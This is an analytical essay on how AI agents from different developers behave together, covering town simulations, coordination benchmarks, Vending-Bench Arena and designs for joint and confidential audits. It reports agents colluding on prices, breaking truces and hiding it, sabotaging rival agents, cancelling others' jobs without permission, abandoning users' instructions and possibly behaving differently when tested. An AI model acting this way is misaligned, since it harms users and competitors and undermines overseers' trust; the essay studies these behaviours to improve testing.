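| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The crime counts come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web page about the same runs. GPT-5 Mini's low count is weak evidence that its agents were law-abiding, because they neglected to keep themselves alive and all died within a week.

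Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but none in the town with only Claude agents. Emergence AI concludes that safety is a property of the whole ecosystem and that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

### Was the mixed town worse than expected?

The simplest forecast assumes that each agent in the mixed town commits as many crimes as the average agent in its own model's town. The three Gemini agents would together commit about 205 crimes, the three Grok agents about 55, and the other four almost none, for a total of about 260. The web page reports 352, about a third more than the forecast, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to only 237, slightly less than the forecast. Neither source explains the discrepancy, so we can't tell from the totals whether mixing increased crime.

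Crimes per action give a better forecast because some agents died early and some acted far more often than others. Each forecast in the table below is the number of actions a model's agents took in the mixed town, multiplied by that model's crimes per action in its own town. The forecasts are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

| Model | Rate in own town | Rate in mixed town | Crimes forecast | Crimes in the breakdown |
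|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 276 | 219 |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 105 | 10 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 4 | 5 |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **385** | **237** |

On this measure, the mixed town had nearly 40% less crime than expected, and Grok accounts for most of the difference. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents. That is hard to reconcile with their description elsewhere of the Claude agents in the same town as living among a "high-violation majority".

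Role assignments may also partly explain why Grok's rate fell in the mixed town, where other models had the more aggressive jobs. In the Grok town, the first fights involved the intelligence specialist, the conflict mediator and the resource strategist. The mediator's instructions recommend "physical confrontations", and the strategist's suggest destabilising rivals. In the mixed town, Gemini agents had both of these roles. Grok kept the intelligence specialist, which committed nine of Grok's ten crimes there.

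A fairer test would compare each agent with the agent in the same role in the town where every agent ran on its model. The paper makes a similar comparison for the risk researcher, which offended in 3.6% of actions in the Grok town and 0.07% when running on Claude in the mixed town. This suggests the choice of model matters a great deal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

That risk researcher, Kade, committed all three Claude offences. By day 10, a Gemini agent, Flora, had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. That looks more like retaliation than a newly learned norm, and Kade's other 4,119 actions broke none of the rules the breakdown tracks. Putting a scripted arsonist in the all-Claude town would help show which it was. If Kade retaliated there too, Anthropic could have found this weakness without using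 anyone else's model.

The Claude town recorded no crimes, but its agents lied a good deal. In 18 confirmed cases, more than in any other town, they begged for credits while secretly holding some. The mixed town had 12 confirmed deceptions, none by a Claude agent. At the Claude town's rate, its two Claude agents would have accounted for three or four, so Claude may have become more honest alongside other models. But the comparison is weak because a lie to five neighbours counts as five cases.

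The whole experiment needs similar caution. The figures come from one representative run per town. Across several runs of each set-up, Emergence AI found that the broad outcomes held but the numbers varied. To save money, it used cheap versions of the models, and stronger ones might behave differently. The agents' instructions also said that punching people would raise an agent's influence, just before saying that it was criminal. In the mixed town, crime levelled off at about the time seven agents died, so the plateau may simply reflect a shortage of criminals and victims. Emergence AI makes no causal claims about the models.

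### One agent for each person

Agents can also interfere with each other when no crime is involved. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving people who share something scarce, such as a budget or a calendar. In one, a single coordinator served everyone, and in the other, each person had a separate agent. The experiments covered two Claude models, two GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Each team appears to have used only one model, since the paper lists its runs one model at a time.

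Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings:

- **A computing budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget that couldn't cover all their jobs. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value as a coordinator, 30% as a team and 7% as a team that couldn't exchange messages. In larger teams, many agents never did anything. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.
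- **A queue for code changes.** Four programmers each wanted a fix included in a software release, but there wasn't time for all of them. Opus 5 teams delivered 81% of the best possible value and the coordinator 92%.
- **A clinic.** Urgent patients needed appointments on a day that was already full. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 93% of the time as a coordinator and 57% as a team. When they arrived in one call, the team nearly caught up.
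- **Group orders and bookings.** One person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team.

The group orders often failed because of bad timing. In 94–99% of completed orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen the request before paying in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, compared with 46% when they reran the same orders without the software.

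Better instructions helped even more in the clinic, where they raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. None of these fixes required access to a model's weights, but they did require someone with authority over the shared software or every agent's instructions. There may be no such person when the agents come from different companies.

In the computing experiment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. If these models shared a budget, a person relying on Opus 5 might keep having jobs stopped or shrunk by the other agents.

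The problem might not show in the team's total score, because runs with such interference usually scored higher. Anthropic could see from its own tests that Opus 5 respects other agents' jobs, but not how much this disadvantages its customers when other agents don't do the same. Testing Opus 5 alongside a scripted agent that cancels jobs would give a first estimate.

Agents also struggle to write code together. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to add two compatible features to the same program. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent building both features. Agents sent vague or late messages, didn't do what they had said they would, and misjudged what their partners were doing. The benchmark can pair different models, but its main results seem to come from pairing each model with itself.

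*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to testing agents with outsiders. It scores 19 current models as teammates, all with the same language-model partners. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 82.2, and the best model with public weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 59.9. The scores help identify good teammates in general, but they can't show how results depend on the pairing, because the partners never change.

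### When every agent is Claude

Every agent in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) ran on a Claude model. The paper is a useful comparison because any failure it reports arose without another developer's model.

In the pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

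Another group had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Repeated requests might have worked for a single agent, but they worked very badly when all the agents made them.

The hidden-information task tested whether agents could combine what they knew. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent showed that the other was better. To choose correctly, agents had to mention what only they knew, and the others had to take it seriously.

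A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Making agents more trusting wouldn't be a simple fix, because an agent that believes every colleague will do better on the first task but worse when a colleague lies. In a related test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

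In one experiment, three copies of a model had conflicting orders to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Each agent soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing it. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

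Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

The truces were not always peaceful or what the users wanted. Mythos 5 agents sometimes locked the others out first and restored their access later. In several runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the agents that lost then abandoned their users' instructions. Asking a person which language to use would have been simpler, and in many of the successful truces the agents did ask for human help.

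These experiments weaken any argument that a mixed group failed because it was mixed, since price fixing, sabotage and poor sharing of information also occur among agents running one company's models. But the truces depended on all three agents agreeing to stop. Mythos 5 might do much worse against agents that keep escalating, as Sonnet 4.6 often did, and Anthropic could test that pairing without another developer's help.

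### Does mixing models help or hurt?

The main argument for mixing models is that in a monoculture, where many agents rely on the same or similar models, the agents tend to make the same mistake at the same time. When 30 Claude agents started building a game together, 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. In a repeated game where each agent could cooperate or betray the others, all the agents betrayed at the same moment, and all did worse as a result. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, partly because they won't all be Claudes.

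Some evidence suggests that mixing models reduces this conformity. In Emergence World, the all-Claude town voted yes 98% of the time, while the mixed town held more votes and was much more divided. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which teams of different models did better on tasks than single-model teams.

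The most direct comparison comes from *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), which ran a game with older models from six developers. In each round, five agents receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a shared pool. The pool grows by 60% and the agents split it equally, so each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.32 to the agent that gave it. A selfish agent therefore gives nothing. In some versions, a manager can reward or fine the agents.

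Qwen was the least cooperative model. In all-Qwen groups with a manager, its agents contributed something 56–76% of the time. In mixed groups with an elected manager, they always contributed, giving an average of 19 of their 20 tokens. The agents didn't know which models the others ran on, so the Qwen agents must have been responding to how the others behaved.

The mix of models mattered more without the manager. Cooperation barely changed in the one mixed group without Qwen, but fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the other five. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that cooperation can survive one free-rider in a group but not two. They cite groups of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, where cooperation stayed at 99.5%.

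The other results don't fully support this. One of the five groups that got worse lost at least nine points even though it included only one of the two habitual free-riders, Qwen, and not Grok. Four Claude agents apparently limited Qwen's free-riding better than four agents from different developers did.

Mixing models can also give one of them unusual influence. Roytburg and Ippolito simulated 214 small social networks using open models from five developers. Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted 1.42 times their share of comments, whatever personality they had. An agent's model explained 10% of the variation in comments per post when a network contained two models, and 32% when it contained four. The four-model networks also had twice as many agents and left out one of the five models, so the number of models may not explain the whole increase. The study measured attention and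 didn't test whether agents copied the posts they replied to.

Whether mixing models helps depends largely on whether bad conduct spreads. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of responding badly to an unusual message. If ten copies of one model always fail together, the chance that all ten fail is 1%. If ten different models fail independently, there is almost no chance that all ten fail, but about a 10% chance that at least one does. Mixing is therefore safer if a single failure stays small, but riskier if one agent can persuade the rest to join in.

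*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models the spread of unsafe strategies between agents as an epidemic, and separates inventing a strategy from adopting one that another agent supplies. Suppose all the agents run on model A, each agent that adopts a strategy exposes three others, and exposed agents adopt it half the time. Each adoption then leads to an average of 1.5 more, and the strategy spreads. If half the agents instead run on model B, and those agents adopt it only 10% of the time, each adoption leads to an average of 3 × (0.25 + 0.05) = 0.9 more, and the strategy eventually stops spreading.

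The same mixture is much more dangerous than a group running only model B. In that group, each case leads to 0.3 more, so an average outbreak reaches 1.4 agents, including the first. Adding model A raises that average to 10. A mixed group can therefore be safer than one uniform group and more dangerous than another. Emergence World roughly fits this pattern, since its mixed town had less crime than the Gemini town but more than the Claude town.

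The experiments with mixed groups suggest that good conduct can spread too. Qwen contributed more when it played with other models, and Grok may have committed fewer offences, whereas Claude's worse conduct consisted of three acts by one agent whose house had burned down. But none of these experiments compared how often an agent adopts a harmful plan from another developer's model with how often it adopts the same plan from a copy of itself.

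## Could developers test their models together?

In a joint evaluation, agents from several organisations run together in one environment. Companies and governments also use "joint testing" for exercises in which several organisations examine one model at a time, and most joint testing so far has been of this kind. If two developers each sent difficult requests to the buyer's agent from the server deal, they would probably find more weaknesses than one developer would, but they wouldn't learn how that agent behaves with the seller's agent.

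### Several testers, one model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Each company relaxed some of its own filters that would have blocked the tests. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 protected secrets in their instructions about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning models, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 or o4-mini. In tests of how often models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but also invented more facts.

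*Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (Techzine, 2025) reports that neither company's tests revealed a seriously misaligned model. Anthropic found that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, and that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped more readily with misuse, such as making drugs.

These tests examined one model at a time. In one, OpenAI sent Claude messages that people had written to trip up particular OpenAI models, without adapting them to Claude's replies. A fixed script is useful for comparing models, but it can't show how two agents affect each other, because one side never reacts.

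The exchange showed that rivals can test each other's models without sharing weights. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and suggested that standard testing software would make future rounds easier. But the special access soon ended in the two companies' dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

Governments have also worked together to test agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. Singapore led one part, which used 158 tasks in nine languages, half about fraud and half about leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly harmful, some were ordinary requests with a prompt injection in a file, and some were vague requests that a careless agent might handle unsafely. The testers ran two unnamed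 models as agents, each on its own, and used two other models and human annotators to judge the results. Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity.

The participants cared more about improving their methods than about the models' scores. Some of the existing tests they drew on used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so the tools' outputs varied between runs. The participants wrote fixed tools by hand instead, so that agents in every language faced the same conditions. A joint evaluation can't be this consistent because the other agent's replies will vary, so it needs many more runs to separate a real effect from chance.

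### Vending-Bench Arena

The best-known test that runs different developers' models together is Vending-Bench Arena, from Andon Labs. It grew out of Vending-Bench 2, in which a single agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, the agent has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, and its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, can email each other, and are told to make more money than their rivals. A run lasts about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on a slide that Andon co-founder Lukas Petersson showed at AI Engineer (2026).

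In an early round, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, persuading Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. It also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, Futurism reported.

The round that Andon published in July 2026 matched Anthropic's Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Opus 5 joined or proposed several schemes to coordinate prices. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. After breaking one agreement with Kimi, Opus 5 didn't tell it for a week, during which Kimi faced price cuts from both rivals, according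 to TechFeed. Over six runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

Five days earlier, as TechFeed points out, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, because Anthropic's standard audits didn't have the model compete with other companies' agents for money.

The broken truces aren't necessarily an interaction effect. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that models misbehave more in the Arena than when they run a machine alone. But the Arena adds rivals, a way to contact them and a reason to beat them, all at once. Running Opus 5 against copies of itself with the same instructions would help show whether the other developers' models made a difference.

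At least part of the cause seems to lie with one developer. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed the lying and cartels of earlier Claude models to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left these out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception, but the model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors, and it made less money than they did.

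The improvement didn't last in Anthropic's next model in the Arena, Fable 5, which was the only one to propose price-fixing when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in Andon's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, but it is consistent with the models' emails. Fable 5 wrote to other agents about six times as often as Opus 4.8, and a larger share of its emails were about coordinating.

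The Arena is therefore good evidence that an outsider can run a mixed market and find conduct that a developer would want to correct. It is less useful for predicting how deployed agents will behave, because Andon sets up the agents itself and doesn't use the scaffolds that real companies have built. It also ranks contestants by profit, so a developer that fixes its model's conduct may lower the model's rank.

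### Who could organise a joint test?

One option is a permanent sandbox, a copy of a marketplace with no real money in it, where companies can connect their current agents at any time. An independent host would keep it running and maintain the test cases. OpenAI said the American and British government AI institutes could help standardise tests between developers, and they also seem plausible hosts for the sandbox.

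A voluntary sandbox would probably attract only the most careful companies. A marketplace can avoid this by requiring agents to take part in joint exercises before they can trade there. This suits what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, where companies have already accepted common rules. The requirement wouldn't work on the open web, and a company that disliked the test could move to a marketplace without one.

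Joint exercises could also improve the simulated counterparties that companies use when real ones aren't available. The host could record how real agents negotiate, remove the companies' secrets, and build a library of typical and difficult counterparties for members to test against between exercises.

An outside audit of a whole market would examine real transactions instead of test runs. The auditor would collect data from every company on its prices, complaints and models, then look for patterns that no single company could see, such as prices that rise only when all the sellers use agents. Economists did something like this with German petrol stations, whose prices were public. For private deals between agents, an auditor would need either a marketplace's cooperation or legal power to demand records. Auditors would also find harm only after it had happened, so audits could complement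 sandboxes but not replace them.

### A joint test in seven steps

Suppose an online marketplace for servers has six buyers and four sellers, each with its own agent. It could run a joint test like this:

1. **Companies enter the agents they really use.** Each agent keeps its usual model, tools and standing instructions, and runs on its owner's computers. The owner tells the host in confidence which model and version it uses. The host assigns budgets and minimum prices for the test, so nobody has to reveal real ones.

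2. **The host tests each agent alone.** It uses scripted counterparties, such as a seller who refuses every discount. From the results, it predicts how often each pair will fail to agree, overspend or misunderstand an order. Without these predictions, nobody could tell an interaction effect from an ordinary weakness in one agent.

3. **The agents meet.** There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of buyer and seller. Each pair negotiates 300 times, enough to reveal most failures that occur 1% of the time, which makes 7,200 negotiations in total. The host then runs 50 longer simulations in which all ten agents trade at once, because cartels among sellers wouldn't show up in pairs.

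4. **The host records what happened.** It logs every message, offer and payment with the time. After each deal it also asks both agents separately what they have agreed, including the day on which the servers will arrive. That question would have caught the late delivery. Each owner keeps its agent's internal records for three months in case the host needs to investigate.

5. **Each company sees its own results.** It gets its own agent's transcripts, with the counterparties' names removed. With its permission, the host also sends them to the model's developer. Because some developers ban competitors from training on their models' output, everyone agrees at the start that developers may use these transcripts to fix the failures found. The host publishes only totals for each type of failure.

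6. **Agreed thresholds trigger a fix.** One payment above an agent's authority is enough, and so is one price agreement between sellers. For misunderstandings, the threshold might be more than six in a pair's 300 negotiations. The host first tries a change to the shared rules, such as defining "delivery" as arrival, because nobody then has to retrain anything. If that fails, it replaces each agent in turn with a scripted one to find out whose behaviour needs to change. It can suspend an agent, but its owner decides how to repair it.

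7. **Changes trigger new tests.** If a seller switches models, the host repeats the tests with all six buyers, which takes 1,800 negotiations. All ten agents trade together again every three months. A developer may also update a model without its customers noticing, so the host runs 20 negotiations per pair each week to catch any large changes.

This would have a good chance of catching the late servers and some chance of catching a cartel. It could easily miss a failure that needs hundreds of agents or occurs once in 100,000 deals.

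The sixth step also has a gap, because the marketplace can't require a developer to retrain its model, even if that is the right repair. The developer may have thousands of other customers who are happy with the model as it is. A group of companies with the same complaint, and transcripts to support it, would at least be harder to ignore than one company.

### Secrets, cost and agents that recognise a test

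Companies may be reluctant to enter their agents for fear of revealing trade secrets. The design above protects scaffolds and weights by leaving them on the owners' computers, as the 2025 exchange did with weights. Transcripts can still reveal negotiating tactics, so rivals shouldn't see each other's. This secrecy could also let a company enter a better-behaved agent than the one it uses. The host can check for this by comparing test results with live deals. Cryptographic or hardware proof of which model is running would be a stronger check.

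Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least for pairs. At a dollar per negotiation, 7,200 negotiations cost $7,200. If each company ran the same tests separately, both sides would test every pair, for $14,400 in total. The longer simulations cost more. If each of ten agents takes 2,000 turns, as in the Arena, 50 simulations involve a million turns, or $50,000 at five cents per turn. Someone also has to read the results. Automated judges can do most of this, but the host would need to check their judgments against human ones, as the government exercise did.

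Agents that recognise a test are harder to deal with. According to Retail Systems, the models in the Arena recognised that they were in a simulation and still deceived each other. They may have treated it as a game, in which case agents deployed in the real world could behave better. But an agent could also behave well in a test because it suspects that someone is watching. According to TechFeed, Petersson argues that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulated business from a real one, so developers shouldn't dismiss bad conduct in a simulation as play.

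The host can make tests more realistic by using old orders from the marketplace. With the companies' consent, it could also use its own money to place a few test orders among the live ones. If agents overspend in 1% of test deals but 4% of comparable live deals, the tests are unrealistic in some way, whether or not the agents recognised that they were being tested.

Giving agents real tools makes a test more realistic, but it also lets them do real damage. The government exercise used only simulated tools for this reason, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test that was supposed to be isolated. A sandbox with ten companies' agents would need limited network access, continuous monitoring, and someone with the authority to stop every agent at once.

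### Does competition law stand in the way?

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which asks whether an agreement harms competition more than it helps it. A joint safety test would probably fall under this rule, but companies have recently had reason to worry about any cooperation on safety.

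On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, and asked to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that their case rests largely on what happened on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

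Joint tests don't require anyone to slow down, so the lawsuit doesn't directly threaten them. The risk would be greater if participants agreed not to release any model until it had passed, because rivals would then be controlling each other's release dates. Competing sellers also mustn't use the test to learn each other's prices. In the design above, the host sets the thresholds, rivals don't see each other's transcripts, and each company makes its own repair and release decisions. A host that suspends agents also has to apply the same published standard to all of them, or established sellers could use the host to keep out a new one.

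In his essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work. The 2025 exchange went ahead without a waiver, which supports Altman's point, at least for testing. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes allow more collective safety work than one would expect from the debate over a waiver.

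An antitrust exemption has some support. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt in Congress, and *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government could authorise such cooperation itself. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

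In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. According to its report *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to weighing safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. In that case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected the argument. This is a serious problem for an agreed slowdown but much less of one for a joint test, because a well-designed test doesn't need to reduce competition.

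Several of the experts suggested that companies ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently expects to challenge a specific plan. The FTC can give a similar advisory opinion. A joint test with a written design suits this kind of review because officials could check exactly what information passes between rivals. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the two agencies are also updating their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000. The new guidelines could include joint testing as an example.

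Neither a letter nor guidelines would stop private customers from suing, as the chatbot subscribers did. This is the best argument for an exemption, but it is weak if developers only test their models together, because subscribers would struggle to show that testing harmed them if it involved no product delays or price sharing.

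## Could several companies' models be audited together without revealing them?

In the marketplace's joint test, every agent stays on its owner's computers. This means each owner can record the test questions and train on them later, and the host can't look inside either model to find out why a negotiation failed. A confidential audit would run model A, model B and an auditor's secret tests together, and release only the results that all three parties had agreed on.

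The simplest way to audit two companies' models together would be to give the auditor a copy of both. But Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no developer that has handed over its most advanced weights just to keep a benchmark secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which a model's owner and its evaluator each need something that the other wants to keep private. In a joint audit, this problem arises between the auditor and each developer, and also between the two developers, who are hiding their models from each other.

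Four technologies could help, but only secure hardware can currently run very large models while hiding everyone's material. The other three rely more on mathematics and less on trust, but each either is far too slow or doesn't keep the tests secret.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that the computer's operator can't read it. Remote attestation is a signed hardware report of which code the enclave is running. Together they work like this:

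1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt its memory. That key disappears when the enclave stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, which would reveal any alteration.
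4. Each party sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and that number.
5. Each party compares the hashes with those of software it has inspected, and uploads its data only if they match.

The random number shows that the report is new. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that without this check, an attacker who broke into one session could reuse its report on a fake server indefinitely.

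The parties have to trust the chip's manufacturer, partly because nobody outside the company can inspect the chip's lowest-level code. They also have to trust the software in the enclave. Attestation identifies a program but doesn't stop it from sending secrets out, so someone has to read the program's code first.

Enclaves can run models with little loss of speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a loss of 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss on the newer B200 of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. The largest model in these experiments is GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights and ran across eight H200 chips in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026).

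Two models of that size would probably need two groups of chips. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), chips of the H100's generation can be protected together only if one customer gets the whole connected group, while the newer B300 can divide a group into secure sets of one, two, four or eight chips. An audit could put each model in its own set and encrypt the messages between them. Trask and colleagues list clusters of several machines as future work.

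### Physical attacks

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that the attack can extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including keys that undermine the attestation of Nvidia's chips. Someone with those keys could make an unprotected machine look like a secure one. The equipment is cheap, and neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, according to SC Media. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explains that its enclaves were never meant to withstand physical attacks.

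Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, and would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break the guarantees. TEE.fail suggests this is too optimistic, because whoever controls the building may not need the manufacturer's help.

The attack requires physical access, so a guarded machine on neutral ground would still offer decent protection. Neutral ground may be hard to find, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest clouds and all develop their own models. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a design for rival states that doesn't require a chip both sides trust, but the design also depends on physical security.

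### Computing with numbers that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. One method splits every secret number into random shares and gives them to different servers. Suppose one of a model's weights is 3 and the auditor's input is 5. The developer splits 3 into 10 and −7, and the auditor splits 5 into −4 and 9. One server gets 10 and −4, and the other gets −7 and 9. To add the secrets, each server adds its own shares, giving 6 and 2, which sum to 8.

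Multiplication takes more work. The servers also need shares of two random numbers, say 4 and 2, and of their product, 8. They work out and reveal only the differences 3 − 4 = −1 and 5 − 2 = 3, which disclose nothing about the secrets because the 4 and the 2 are random and still hidden. The answer is then

3 × 5 = 8 + (−1 × 2) + (3 × 4) + (−1 × 3) = 15

and each server can calculate its own share of it. A language model does billions of multiplications for every token, the word fragment that it reads or writes at each step, so the servers have to exchange enormous amounts of data.

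The parties don't need to trust a chip's manufacturer, but they must trust the servers not to pool their shares. The faster versions also rely on everyone following the protocol, and they don't prove which weights a developer put in.

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, credits a system called PUMA with the first test on a model with 7 billion weights. PUMA took about five minutes per token, so a negotiation of 4,000 tokens would take about two weeks. Most tests use models about the size of BERT, a 2018 language model with a few hundred million weights at most. Adding parties slows the computation further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), a very small network took 72 milliseconds with two parties and 158 with four.

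Homomorphic encryption lets one party calculate with another's encrypted numbers. In a toy version, the auditor encrypts 3 and 5 by multiplying them by a secret number, 17, and sends the developer 51 and 85. The developer's weights are 2 and 4, so it computes 2 × 51 + 4 × 85 = 442. The auditor divides by 17 and gets 26, the same as 2 × 3 + 4 × 5, though the developer never saw the 3 or the 5. Real schemes also add random noise for security. The noise grows with each calculation, and removing it is slow.

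In a joint audit, the auditor could hold the key while the two developers took turns adding encrypted messages to a conversation that neither could read. The auditor would have to trust each developer to use the right weights and do the calculations honestly. *From Models to Services* again puts the practical limit at about 7 billion weights, in a system called BumbleBee that combines this encryption with multi-party computation. It describes both methods as orders of magnitude slower than ordinary use.

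### Proving which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the developer to one set of weights without disclosing them. The developer then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights turn a given input into a given output.

Many of these proofs turn the calculation into polynomials and compare them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the verifier picks one of 10<sup>19</sup> possible points at random after the developer has committed to its polynomials, a false claim has at most a one in 10<sup>16</sup> chance of passing that check.

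With these proofs, the verifier doesn't have to trust the developer or its hardware. But the developer reads the input to run the model, so the proofs don't keep an auditor's tests secret. They would suit a joint test in which each developer proves that its own model produced its half of a negotiation.

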